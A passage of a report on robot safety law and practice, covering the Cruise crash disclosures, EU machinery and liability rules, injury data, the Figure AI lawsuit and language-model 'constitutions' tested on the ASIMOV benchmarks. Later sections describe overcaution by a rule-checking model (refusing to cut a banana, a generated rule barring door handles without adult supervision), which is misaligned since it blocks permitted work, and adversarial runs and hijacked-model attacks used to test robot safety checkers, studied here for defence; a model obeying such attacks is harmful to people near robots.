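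The workplace rule applies whether a robot, a ladder or a forklift caused the injury. If the delivery robot put a porter in hospital, the employer would have to tell OSHA within 24 hours, but the rule would not require the robot's maker to report anything. If the robot hit a patient or visitor instead, neither US duty in the table would apply.

Article 73 comes closest to what the engineers' proposals need, because it puts the duty on the maker and covers harm to anybody. It depends on the act's rules for high-risk AI, which the EU has postponed to December 2027 for some types of system and August 2028 for others, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026). The provider must report once it has established a causal link between the AI and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. A maker could therefore argue that a patient simply tripped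 and that it had nothing to report. The US order leaves less room for this argument, because NHTSA counts the reporting deadline from when a company receives notice of an alleged crash, even from a news story that it hasn't verified.

### The Cruise collision

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car braked but hit her and stopped with her underneath.

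The car's software then misclassified the crash as a side impact, which it was programmed to handle by pulling over and clearing the road. That would be a reasonable safe state after a scrape with another car, but with a person trapped underneath, the car should have stayed where it was. It moved forward about 20 feet (6 m) at up to roughly 7 mph (11 km/h), dragging her and injuring her severely.

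Cruise's staff knew about the dragging by the next morning. The company's statements to the press described the human driver's part and the initial stop but left out the dragging that followed. In meetings with officials, employees played or tried to play the full video but did not mention the dragging, and a poor internet connection disrupted the playback in some meetings. Cruise also omitted the dragging from its first written report to NHTSA, due within a day under the rules at the time, and from the update due within ten days.

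California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying that the company had misrepresented the safety of its technology. Cruise then stopped its driverless service across the country and recalled 950 cars to change how the software responded after a crash. The fines came in 2024:

- California's Public Utilities Commission imposed $112,500.
- NHTSA imposed $1.5 million for the incomplete reports.
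- Cruise paid a criminal fine of $500,000 in an agreement with federal prosecutors, in which it admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation.

The fines totaled about $2.1 million, a small sum for a company of Cruise's size. Losing the permits hurt Cruise far more, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

Cruise had the video and the data, so a better recorder would not have prevented the incomplete disclosure. A longer deadline would not have been enough either, because the ten-day update had the same omission. The regulators needed direct access to the recording, or a form with a specific question about what the car did after the impact. A form that relies on the company's own narrative is weaker, and the narrative is one of the three fields that companies may ask NHTSA to keep from the public.

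A law firm that reviewed the affair for Cruise blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators, but did not find that employees had intended to deceive them. It also found that managers had been preoccupied with correcting press reports that blamed the Cruise car for the original collision. Fear of bad publicity can therefore make a company less candid even when the law requires it to report.

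### Rates, candour and privacy

Crash reports alone do not show which robots are safest. If one maker reports 20 injuries in 4 million hours of operation and another reports 5 in 200,000 hours, the first has 5 injuries per million hours and the second has 25. Under its order, NHTSA collects crash reports but not each fleet's total mileage. NHTSA warns that its public charts can also overcount crashes, partly because several companies may report the same crash with different details.

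Researchers can calculate incident rates when they know how much people use a machine. One study cited by Winfield and colleagues found 1,391 injuries and 144 deaths in US reports on robotic surgery from 2000 to 2013, a period with more than 1.75 million procedures. That is about 79 reported injuries and 8 reported deaths per 100,000 procedures. These rates do not measure how often the robots caused harm, because patients may die during surgery for other reasons and hospitals may not report every case. For delivery robots, hours of use would be easy to obtain because each robot can record its own running time. A regulator could require makers to submit the total every year.

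A single report can still be valuable without a rate of incidents per mile. When a Cruise car pulled over with a person underneath it, that one incident was enough to identify a safety problem, regardless of how many miles the company's cars had driven.

Publicity is a more serious problem, because people who expect punishment or headlines have a reason to keep quiet. Aviation deals with this partly by separating safety investigations from decisions about blame. Airlines often keep their safety teams apart from line management so that staff can speak openly. In the United States, NASA has also run a confidential reporting system for near misses since 1976. Pilots, controllers and mechanics send in reports, and NASA removes their names before sharing the lessons. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days, but the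 protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

Near misses are worth collecting because they are much more common than injuries. According to Winfield and colleagues, England's health service receives over 2 million reports of safety incidents a year, and only about 50,000 involve moderate or severe harm or death. A similar system for robots could let a porter report, without being named to his employer, that a delivery robot had nearly hit a child. The maker would still have to report injuries publicly, because a confidential channel would have helped a company like Cruise keep them from the public.

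*The case for an ethical black box* presents the recorder as essential for establishing accountability, but if separating investigation from blame meant that only safety investigators could use the log, an injured patient might be unable to prove that the robot was defective. A reasonable compromise would protect what people tell the investigators but give the patient's lawyers the factual log. The porter could then admit a mistake without supplying evidence against himself, and the maker could not hide a failed sensor.

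Recorders also collect data on people who never agreed to it. In a hospital corridor, a camera image every ten seconds will show patients in their nightclothes, and a microphone may pick up a conversation with a doctor. The draft of IEEE 7001 partly addresses this, since its levels for the public include warnings and information about the data a robot collects. The hospital cleaning robot in its worked example records no personal data.

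Leaving out images would make some accidents impossible to explain. If the delivery robot's neural network failed to detect a patient, the distance and motor data would show that the robot drove on, but only the image might show why. The robot could instead overwrite its images after a minute unless it brakes hard, its bumper touches something or a member of staff presses a button to save them. The button matters because if the robot narrowly misses a patient it hasn't detected, neither the brakes nor the bumper would trigger a save.

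## Legal duties, certification and the injury record

Most of a robot maker's legal duties apply before the robot goes on sale. In the European Union, the maker first assesses the risks and applies a product standard if a suitable one exists. Either the maker or an outside body then checks that the robot complies with the law. If the robot still injures someone, logs and accident reports help, and the maker may have to pay compensation.

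### Assessing and reducing the risk

Under ISO 12100, designers start by setting the machine's limits, including who will use it, where, and how it could foreseeably be misused. A hospital delivery robot may be meant to carry insulin, for example, but patients will also lean on it and children will try to ride it. The designers then list the hazards and estimate each risk. The probability of harm depends on how often people are exposed to the hazard, how likely a dangerous event is and whether people can avoid the harm. If the risk is too high, the designers reduce it and repeat the assessment.

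Robot makers must reduce risk in a fixed order. They first try to remove the hazard through the design, for example by rounding the robot's corners or lowering its speed. They then add protection against the remaining risk, such as a scanner that triggers a stop. Finally, they provide warnings and training.

*Novel Robotic Arm Working-Area AI Protection System* describes a fatal accident in 1984 that shows the weakness of training. A die-casting operator with 15 years' experience died when an industrial robot trapped him between its rear end and a steel safety bar. He had completed a one-week robotics course three weeks earlier. A person-wide gap between the robot and the bar would have protected him even if he had forgotten the whole course.

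To find the performance level that a safety function needs, designers can use a decision tree in ISO 13849-1. Its three questions give these results for the delivery robot's protective stop:

| Design and setting | Likely injury | Exposure | Can people avoid it? | Performance level required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m/s, mostly staff | Serious | Frequent | Usually | d |
| 1.0 m/s, many frail patients | Serious | Frequent | Rarely | e |
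| 0.25 m/s, padded bumper | Slight | Frequent | Rarely | c |

If the maker decides that patients cannot step aside, the required level rises from d to e, which permits only a tenth as many dangerous failures. Because the maker judges this itself and a stricter answer costs it money, an outside reviewer should examine the reasons for each answer as well as the final level.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, makes much the same procedure a legal duty. It replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. The new assessment must also cover hazards the maker can foresee from the way a robot is meant to evolve after sale.

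### Dividing the work between maker and integrator

ISO 10218 applies the general procedure to industrial robots. Part 1 covers the robot. Its maker has to provide an emergency stop, an enabling device and safety functions of a stated reliability, and publish how long the arm takes to stop and how far it travels while stopping. Part 2 covers the finished installation. The integrator assesses the risks of the gripper, workpiece, layout and task, chooses the safeguards and tests the result.

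The integrator uses the maker's stopping data to calculate the separation distance. Suppose an arm stops in 0.4 s with a light gripper. Someone walking at 1.6 m/s covers 0.64 m in that time. If the integrator fits a heavier gripper and the arm then needs 0.6 s, the person covers 0.96 m, so the scanner has to detect people 0.32 m further away. The maker is at fault if its figures were wrong, but the integrator is at fault if the figures were right and it used the ones for the light gripper.

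European law also divides duties between the maker of a robot arm and the integrator. A bare arm is "partly completed machinery" because it can't perform a specific task by itself. Its maker declares which requirements the arm meets and supplies assembly instructions. The integrator who turns it into a working cell counts as the manufacturer of the whole machine.

An operator can also take on a manufacturer's duties by making a "substantial modification", which may be purely digital. If the hospital raised the delivery robot's speed from 1.0 to 1.5 m/s, the stopping distance would double from 0.7 m to about 1.4 m. The hospital would become responsible for the modified robot if the maker had not planned for the change and the higher speed required an extra sensor that altered the safety control system. Changing the colour of the status light would not have this effect.

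ISO 13482 is the main standard for robots outside industry. Its 2014 edition covers three types of personal care robot: mobile servants that fetch and carry, physical assistants such as wearable supports, and carriers that transport people. It deals with hazards such as collisions, instability and wrong decisions by the robot. It excludes medical devices, toys, flying robots and anything faster than 20 km/h. ISO has drafted a revision that covers service robots more generally.

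The delivery robot resembles a mobile servant, but the 2014 edition was written mainly for personal care, not hospital logistics. The robot's maker would probably have to combine parts of several standards and explain the choice.

### When a voluntary standard gains legal force

ISO standards are voluntary by default. In the EU, a standard gains legal effect when European standards bodies adopt it and the European Commission publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal. A machine that meets the standard then has a *presumption of conformity* with the legal requirements the standard covers. The maker may use another method, but must then show that the machine satisfies those requirements.

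The new edition of ISO 10218 gained this status on 7 September 2026, when the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015* (2026) added both parts to the list for the old directive. That list expires when the Machinery Regulation replaces the directive, so this presumption will last about four and a half months. The Commission must publish references separately for the new regulation.

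An integrator won't be free to ignore the standard even if there is a gap between the two lists. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises manufacturers to base their risk assessments on current technical standards until harmonised ones appear, and to consider the state of science and technology to limit their liability. A court could treat a published stopping-distance test as evidence of what a careful maker would have done, whether or not the Official Journal lists it.

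Makers of most machinery can assess conformity themselves. They compile a technical file, sign a declaration and attach the CE mark. The European Parliament lists six categories that always require third-party assessment, including vehicle lifts and safety components whose behaviour is fully or partly self-evolving through machine learning. An ordinary delivery robot with a fixed safety program isn't in any of these categories, although its laser scanner belongs to a category with its own assessment rules.

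### What the Machinery Regulation requires of robots

The regulation turns parts of all four of the engineers' requirements into law:

| Requirement | What the regulation demands | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable behaviour | The robot stays within its defined task and movement space and, where relevant, communicates its planned actions | Speeds and distances |
| Control authority | Using one control position locks out the others, except for stops | Which person outranks another |
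| Stopping, cancelling and undoing | Stop controls have priority over start controls | Orderly cancellation and reversibility |
| Detecting and reporting faults | A fault in the control system must not cause a hazard; the robot keeps certain logs | What a fault message should contain |

A self-evolving machine designed to work with some autonomy must communicate to operators, in a way they can understand, what it is going to do and why. The regulation defines operators as the people who install, run, clean, repair or move a machine, so it doesn't clearly require the delivery robot to signal its planned actions to a visitor in the corridor.

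#### Behaviour that evolves

A self-evolving robot may not act outside its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times. Neither the robot nor its operators may change its settings or rules in ways that could create a hazard, even during a learning phase. Suppose the delivery robot learns to cut the corner near the pharmacy. The maker must have considered this kind of change before selling the robot, and the new route must stay within the mapped area. If the robot also learned to let people come closer before it braked, it would be changing the limits of a safety function, which the regulation prohibits if a hazard could result.

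The need for third-party assessment depends on whether the learning system performs a safety function. Software that only learns quicker routes does not need it, but software that learns to recognise people so it can stop the robot probably does.

The regulation's definitions do not include "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether the rule covers a neural network that the maker trains and then freezes before sale. "Evolving" suggests a system that changes in use, and the references to a learning phase support this reading. But the list of components that need outside assessment also refers to "machine learning approaches", which the maker of a frozen network has used. Exempting frozen networks would be hard to justify on safety grounds. They are easier to test because they do not change, but they can fail to detect a person just as changing ones can.

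#### Supervision from a distance

Under the regulation, an autonomous mobile machine's supervisory function may allow a remote supervisor only to stop the machine, start it or move it to a safe position. She must be able to see its movement and working area, directly or through a camera, and its protective devices must be working. The machine must also alert her to dangerous situations that require her to intervene.

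These limits prevent a supervisor from restarting the delivery robot while a child is trapped behind it, out of her sight. But they also seem to stop her redirecting it from ward 4 to ward 6, because that isn't a stop, a start or a move to safety. The maker could sensibly argue that dispatching is a separate function from supervision, since a new destination creates little danger if the robot's own safety functions still control how it gets there. A guideline with a worked example would be useful.

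#### Software and decision logs

The machine must log interventions and the versions of safety software installed, and keep the log for five years after each upload. Self-evolving machines must also record data on how their software-based safety systems reach decisions, and keep those data for one year.

The regulation does not specify which data to record. Based on the earlier figures, sensor records taken ten times a second for 4,000 hours a year would take up 44 GB. Adding an image every ten seconds would bring the total to nearly 490 GB. A maker that left out the images to save space might still comply, even though investigators can't explain some accidents without them.

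Both provisions also limit the logs' purpose to demonstrating conformity after a reasoned request from a national authority. The Machinery Regulation gives injured patients no right to the logs, so they must rely on liability law to obtain evidence.

EU countries set the penalties and must notify the Commission of their rules by 20 October 2026. The regulation requires fines to be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive" but doesn't set an amount.

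### How the 2026 omnibus moved the AI rules

A camera system that recognises people so that a robot can stop may be both a safety component of a machine and a high-risk AI system. Under the AI Act as originally passed, its maker would have had to satisfy both the machinery rules and the act's rules for high-risk AI. In July 2026, the Digital Omnibus on AI, an EU regulation that amends several laws, moved machinery from Section A of the act's first annex to Section B. As a result, most of the act's duties no longer apply directly to AI classified as high-risk because of its role in machinery.

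The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect the AI Act's rules on matters such as risk management, data quality, human oversight, logs and monitoring after sale. They must also reflect Article 73, so machinery law will probably require robot makers to report serious incidents.

From January 2027 until around the middle of 2028, AI safety functions in machines will have to meet the general machinery requirements but not these additional ones. Makers of other products also have until then to comply. In the meantime, machinery makers may use suitable AI Act standards to show that high-risk systems comply.

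KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, from the German commission that represents occupational safety interests in standardisation, describes the amendment as long contentious and presented at short notice. DIGITALEUROPE, a technology industry association, welcomed the end of double assessment. Its *AI omnibus* (2026) claims that a typical small or medium-sized firm will save up to €600,000 in its first year. This figure is a maximum, and the association had campaigned for such relief.

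Removing duplicate paperwork need not make a robot less safe, since assessing the same camera twice doesn't make it work better. But the legislation postpones the difficult decisions. EUROGIP, a French body concerned with occupational risks, notes in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that the effect will depend on what the Commission's future rules contain. A vague duty to manage AI risks would add little to the existing assessment, while requiring a test with people in unusual poses could uncover failures that component tests miss.

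### Paying for the harm

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product in its own right. As under the 1985 directive, the injured person generally has the burden of proof but doesn't have to show that the maker was negligent. The new directive makes her case easier to prove in several situations.

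If the delivery robot hits a patient after learning to cut the corner, and she presents a plausible claim, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence. The court presumes the robot was defective if the maker fails to disclose it, if the robot breached a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of injury, or if the robot obviously malfunctioned in normal use. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or causal link that the patient has shown to be likely. The maker can try to disprove any of these presumptions.

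The directive also takes account of a product's ability to keep learning. A maker cannot escape liability just because a defect arose after sale if software, an update or a missing safety update within its control caused the defect. It may still have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, though EU countries can restrict this defence. The defence is unlikely to cover a collision caused by a learned shortcut, because engineers already know that learned behaviour can change for the worse.

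The patient usually has three years to sue, counted from when she knew or should have known of the injury, the defect and who was liable. The maker has to keep the robot's decision log for only one year. If she sues after 18 months, the maker could lawfully have deleted the most useful evidence, unless another rule or a court order required it to keep the data. Makers would be wise to keep the log of every collision for longer, and legislators could require them to.

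Identical robots will also come under different rules depending on when they are placed on the market. A robot placed on the market on 1 December 2026 comes under the old liability rules and the old machinery directive. One placed on the market on 15 December comes under the new liability rules but still under the old machinery directive. One sold in February 2027 comes under both new regimes.

### The United States and China

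The United States puts more of the legal burden on employers. No federal agency approves an industrial robot before sale, and OSHA has no standard specifically for robots. It enforces general rules on machine guards and on isolating power during repairs. It can also use the *general duty clause*, which requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards likely to cause death or serious physical harm.

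Although ANSI/A3 R15.06, the American version of ISO 10218, is voluntary, an inspector can use it to help show that the industry recognises a hazard and that a practical remedy exists. In 2025, the maximum fine for one serious violation was $16,550, less than the price of many robots. Lawsuits by injured people under state product liability law are a greater risk to makers. Makers of consumer robots must also tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission within 24 hours of obtaining information that a defect could create a substantial hazard.

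The American approach lets a maker put a new design into use quickly, and a large damages award may deter carelessness. But it helps only after someone has been hurt and can prove a case. A hospital buying its first delivery robot is also less able to assess the braking software than the company that wrote it.

China marks mandatory national standards GB and recommended ones GB/T. Companies must disclose which standards their products follow, and the products must then meet them. A recommended standard, such as China's version of ISO 13482, can therefore bind a company that has publicly adopted it.

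China has moved quickly on humanoids, but mostly by issuing guidance. In July 2024, industry groups in Shanghai published governance guidelines that told makers to ensure their robots do not threaten human safety and to protect human dignity. The guidelines also called for warning procedures, emergency plans and user training. Early in 2026, a committee under the industry ministry presented a national framework of standards for humanoids and other AI-driven robots, which includes a part on safety and ethics.

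The framework organises standards that committees have written or still need to write. It does not set a maximum impact force or specify how a humanoid must fall. It could help manufacturers and suppliers agree on tests sooner than a dozen separate efforts would, but Chinese hospitals will have enforceable limits only when individual standards set them and laws or contracts require those standards.

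### What the injury figures show

The longest American record comes from Larry Layne of the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH). In *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (2023), he searched the official census of fatal work injuries for robot-related keywords. He found 41 deaths in 26 years, or about 1.6 a year. Stationary robots accounted for 83% of the deaths. In 78% of cases, a robot struck the worker while moving under its own power, often during maintenance.

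In *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, Nathan Sanders, Elif Şener and Karen Chen (2024) searched the reports of severe non-fatal injuries that employers had sent to OSHA from 2015 to 2022 and found 77 robot-related accidents. The 54 accidents involving stationary robots caused 66 injuries, mainly finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso. The 23 involving mobile robots caused 27 injuries, mainly broken legs and feet. The reports omit injuries below OSHA's reporting threshold and many workplaces in states that run their own safety programmes.

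*Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* counts 369 accidents that injured robot operators in South Korea from 2009 to 2019, an average of 34 a year. Manufacturing accounted for 355 of them, or 96%, although it used 89% of industrial robots. The number of reported accidents per robot was therefore about three times as high in manufacturing as elsewhere. The annual figures need some caution because the paper gives 2007, which is outside its stated period, as the year with the fewest accidents.

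South Korea has far more robots per factory worker than the United States, and its figures include injuries that would not meet OSHA's threshold for a severe injury, so its higher count does not show that its rules are weaker.

These studies can't show that safety rules have reduced injuries. Layne counted deaths but did not calculate a rate per robot or per hour worked near one. If the number of robots had quadrupled while deaths stayed constant, the rate per robot would have fallen by 75%. But that fall could be due to better sensors, stronger fences or a shift to less dangerous tasks rather than a new standard. Keyword searches also miss deaths whose descriptions don't mention a robot.

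The number of deaths is also small. At the average rate in Layne's data, about eight people would die in five years. If a new rule halved the true rate, the expected number would fall to four. But even if the rate did not change, there would be about an 11% chance of four or fewer deaths in that time.

Robots can also make work safer by taking over dangerous jobs. Rania Gihleb, Osea Giuntella and colleagues (2022), in *Industrial robots, workers' safety, and health*, found that injury rates fell in US areas that were more exposed to robots. If injuries decline after a new robot standard is introduced, it would be easy to credit the standard with an effect of automation itself.

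A better study would compare similar factories that adopted the same standard at different times, and record near misses and hours of exposure as well as injuries. The existing data are more useful for choosing which hazards to address. The deaths during maintenance, for instance, suggest that makers should design robots so that workers can easily cut and lock off the power before anyone enters the robot's reach.

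### The Figure AI lawsuit

A maker's legal duties depend partly on whether its own safety engineers can object to a design. Robert Gruendel, the former head of product safety at the US humanoid robot maker Figure AI, sued the company in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025, claiming that it fired him for raising such objections. According to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025), he alleges that the company dismissed several of his concerns and proposals because it wanted to bring a humanoid to market quickly.

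Gruendel says he warned Figure's chief executive and chief engineer that the robots were powerful enough to fracture a human skull, Thubron reports in *AI robots with the power to crush skulls?* He also says a malfunctioning robot had cut a gash a quarter of an inch (6 mm) deep in a steel refrigerator door. He alleges that the company "gutted" a safety plan in the same month it closed a large funding round, after he had presented the plan to two prospective investors. Figure dismissed him in September 2025, citing a change in business direction that he calls vague.

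Figure says it dismissed Gruendel for poor performance. It calls his allegations falsehoods and says it will discredit them in court. Gruendel is seeking damages and a jury trial. Both accounts date from November 2025, when the case had just begun and no court had tested them.

The commercial pressure on Figure is easier to establish. Investors put $675 million into the company in early 2024, and it has forecast more than 200,000 robots in factories and homes by 2029. Delaying a launch to add a safety feature would cost the company money immediately, and the injuries the feature prevented would never appear in its accounts.

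If Gruendel's account is true, Figure could discard a safety plan without persuading anyone outside the company. Even if Figure's account is true, it still needed a way to show that it had dealt with his concerns properly. In either case, an independent assessor who could see the original risk assessment, the later changes and the reasons for them would be more useful than a safety chief whose job depends on the people he has to contradict.

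Binding technical rules would also help an engineer in Gruendel's position. California protects employees who report what they reasonably believe to be a breach of the law. An engineer can identify a breach more easily when a rule sets a maximum impact force than when the company has only promised to build a safe robot.

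## Written rules for the robot's AI model, compared with engineered limits

In 2009, roboticists said they couldn't build Asimov's laws into a robot because nobody knew how to program rules written in English. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, recalled this answer because it no longer holds. The AI model that drives a robot can now read rules in ordinary language and compare a proposed action with them. Rules addressed to the robot are therefore now part of working software, although the maker still writes and tests them and is responsible for the result.

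### How a robot constitution works

Suppose the hospital also buys a cleaning robot with an arm. A porter tells it to remove the limescale from a bucket that still contains some bleach. If bleach mixes with an acidic descaler, it gives off poisonous chlorine gas. A robot with a constitution could handle the order like this:

1. The camera takes a picture, and a model that accepts images and text identifies a bucket of bleach, a bottle of descaler and a brush.
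2. A language model turns the order into a proposed action, such as pouring the descaler into the bucket.
3. The same model, or a second one, receives the picture, the proposed action and the text of the constitution. It answers whether the action violates a rule.
4. If it finds no violation, the action goes to the software that moves the arm. Otherwise the robot refuses, or suggests emptying and rinsing the bucket first.

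In Sermanet and colleagues' version, the model also gives a reason and cites the rule, so a technician can see why the robot refused and edit the rule if it was bad. But the constitution is only text at the start of the model's prompt, and nothing forces the model to follow it the way a governor forces a motor to stay below a certain speed.

Google DeepMind tried the idea with AutoRT, a system that sent robots round office buildings to collect training data. In *AutoRT*, Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues (2024) reported about 77,000 task attempts by 53 robots in four buildings over seven months. The robots chose their own tasks. One model described the scene and named five objects in it, and a language model proposed things to do with them. The language model then reviewed its list and, for each task, either chose a control method or rejected the task and gave a reason.

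AutoRT's constitution combined a few general rules adapted from Asimov with safety rules and rules about the robot's body. The safety rules steered the robot away from people, animals, sharp or fragile objects and electrical equipment. The rules about its body excluded heavy loads and anything that needed two arms. Ahn and colleagues wrote that AI models of this kind have "no guarantees on safety" even with good prompts, so they added conventional safety controls. On most of the mobile robots' shifts, one person watched three to five robots.

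The trial showed that a rule check can run on real robots for months. The trial is much weaker evidence that the check would restrain a capable robot, because these robots could do very little. A simple scripted program for picking things up made 95% of the attempts and succeeded in 21% of them. A learned model made some of the other attempts and succeeded in under 5% of those.

### Dangers that speed and force limits miss

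The cleaning robot could release toxic gas into a ward while moving at 0.1 m/s and touching nobody. A force limit accounts for the bottle of descaler only as a weight on the end of the arm, and a separation distance keeps people away from the arm but not from the gas.

Researchers use the term *semantic safety* for dangers that depend on what things are. Sermanet and colleagues give the examples of putting a soft toy on a hot stove and serving peanuts to someone with a nut allergy. In *EMBGuard* (2026), a simulated robot has to wipe a sink that has an electric blender in it. The robot can do this safely if it first moves the blender to the worktop, so the safety check has to run before each step instead of once for the whole task. The example comes from a collection of 161 household scenarios with 388 such risks.

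### Scores with and without a constitution

Sermanet and colleagues built the ASIMOV benchmark to measure how well models recognise these dangers. Since they couldn't stage real accidents, they started with ordinary pictures from robots and head-mounted cameras and had AI models add a hazard, such as a chainsaw on a table, and write instructions to go with it. They also turned injury reports from US hospitals into short scenes and added ethical dilemmas, some from science fiction. People then judged whether the instructions were undesirable, which produced 1,140 labels. A model's score is the share of its answers that match the human ones.

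Researchers tested Gemini 1.5 Pro with hundreds of constitutions. Each test had a normal run and an "adversary" run, in which they prompted the model to swap good and bad but still obey its constitution.

| Rules given to the model | Normal run | Adversary run | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's three laws | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| A two-line appeal to what a good person would do, amended once | 88.8% | 61.3% | 75.1% |
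| 32 generated rules, amended twice | 85.8% | 78.9% | 82.3% |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

Sermanet and colleagues' headline figure of 84.3% is the average in the last row. In the normal run, the same constitution raised the score by only about four points, and some of that gain may come from the wording of the question. Without a constitution, the model had to answer whether an instruction was undesirable, which is a vaguer question than whether it broke a rule. The two-line text beat the 128 rules in the normal run, and a constitution of just three words, "Do no harm", scored 86.3%, so most of the judgement must have come from the model itself.

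The rules made much more difference in the adversary run. But the prompt in that run included an instruction for the corrupted model to adhere strictly to its constitution, and a real attacker would leave that instruction out.

Language models wrote most of the constitutions by drafting a rule for each hazardous scene and merging the rules into a list. To amend a rule, a model invented a situation in which the rule gave the wrong result, then added an exception. For example, Asimov's First Law would stop a robot surgeon from making a cut, so the amended law tells the robot to minimise harm. Amending doesn't always help, and after ten rounds the average score for Asimov's laws had fallen from 75.1% to 67.7%. The best constitution had grown to almost 300,000 characters, about the length of a short novel. A model takes longer to process a text that long, and few hospital managers would read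 it.

In another test, the researchers assumed that an attacker had taken over a self-driving car's main model and made it issue a dangerous command. They asked a second model whether to let the command through. With no constitution and no special prompting, it blocked the command in five of seven situations. One constitution raised this to seven out of seven, and so did better prompting without a constitution. Seven successes are too few to rely on, because a checker that missed a third of such commands would still have about a 6% chance of a perfect score.

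Later comparisons are larger but still small. *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (2026) introduces a method called RuleGraph and tests it on 70 cases. RuleGraph let no attacks through, while a simpler method, in which a model judges a single plan, let two through. RuleGraph also carried out all 40 harmless orders it was given. With no failures in 70 attempts, the true failure rate could still be about 4%.

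A checker can also cause problems by refusing too much. In a live demonstration, Sermanet and colleagues' model rejected cutting a banana because it classified the banana as fragile. One generated rule prohibited the robot from touching door handles without adult supervision.

### The newest Gemini Robotics results

Google DeepMind replaced the first benchmark with ASIMOV-2.0, which it presented in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025). It adds video and tests whether a model respects the limits of a particular robot's body, such as how much it can lift. According to *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots in use, the major models of 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, all had violation rates of at least 30% when they had to consider the robot's limits, the physics and the images together.

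The scores have since risen sharply. On 30 July 2026, Google released Gemini Robotics ER 2, a model that plans a robot's tasks and leaves the movements to another model. Utomo (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2*, copied out these figures from Google's safety chart:

| Model | Safety instruction following | Human proximity (1 m) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | 47.2% | 51.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.4% | 83.4% |
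| Claude Opus 5 | 95.9% | 77.1% |
| Gemini Robotics ER 2 | 97.9% | 93.0% |

Hansen and Xu (2026) explain in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that the first test measures whether a model keeps to physical constraints while it reasons about a task, and the second measures whether it notices people nearby. Google ran these tests on its own models, and its chart compares different models instead of one model with and without a constitution. The improvement is large, but the chart doesn't show how much of it is due to written rules.

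Google also introduced a benchmark called ASIMOV-Agentic, in which the model has to act as a supervisor. Google DeepMind's *Evals* lists four abilities that the benchmark tests: refusing tasks that break operating limits, triggering a protective stop when hardware fails or someone comes too close, keeping the movement model from attempting tasks it can't do, and asking for help when an order is unclear.

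Testing a model's actions is better than testing only its answers, because a model can describe a danger correctly and still act unsafely. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a survey, describes an AI agent that reasoned explicitly about obstacles but produced plans that didn't account for them. It also cites simulations in which robot models that completed over 90% of their tasks behaved unsafely in 18–28% of attempts, which a test that counts only finished tasks would have missed.

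### Response times and failure rates

None of these scores provides the two figures an engineer needs for a safety function, which are its longest possible response time and how often it fails dangerously.

The separation distance for the delivery robot assumed that it reacts within 0.2 s. Utomo reports that the streaming version of Gemini Robotics ER 2 accepts one picture a second. In that second, the robot and a person walking towards it close the gap by 2.6 m, nearly all of the 2.82 m that the robot needs, before the model begins to answer. Its response time then depends on the network and on how much it reasons. Designers could choose a smaller model or have it reason less, but *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* reports that this typically makes it less accurate.

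The failure rate is harder to find. The strictest performance levels for safety functions allow less than one dangerous failure in a million hours. The 93% score on the proximity test can't be converted to an hourly rate without knowing how many chances the robot has to notice each person and whether its misses are independent. Suppose the delivery robot passes 500 people a day in 11 hours of driving, or about 45 an hour. If it had one chance to notice each person and missed 7% of them, it would fail about three times an hour. If it had ten chances, and each miss was independent of the others, it would fail about once in eight billion hours.

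The same score fits both results because a benchmark measures correct answers per question, whereas a failure rate measures failures per hour of use. To convert a score into a failure rate, engineers would need to know how often the robot meets each kind of situation, how many of the wrong answers were missed people and how many were needless stops, and whether mistakes come in runs. Mistakes often do, since a model that misses a patient in a grey gown against a grey wall will probably miss her in the next picture too. Even then, the calculation would hold only if the benchmark pictures resembled what the robot sees in the corridor.

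The maker could instead measure the failure rate directly. It would need about three million hours without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the robot fails less than once in a million hours. A fleet of 1,000 delivery robots would take nine months to drive that many hours, and the maker would have to start again whenever the model changed. According to Utomo, Google released ER 1.6 in April 2026 and scheduled its shutdown for 31 August, so a test begun at release would still have been running when the model was due to shut down.

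*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* suggests that closing the gaps it found would let AI systems meet ISO 13849-1 and the related standard IEC 61508. Better scores would help, but a model with a perfect score on 1,000 questions would still have no certified response time or known failure rate.

Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), tells users not to use the model for safety-critical work and names healthcare as an example. A hospital that let the model decide when the delivery robot should brake would be ignoring those terms. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, which covers the earlier version 1.5, states that the feature that stops work when a person approaches is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

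### Refusing harmful orders

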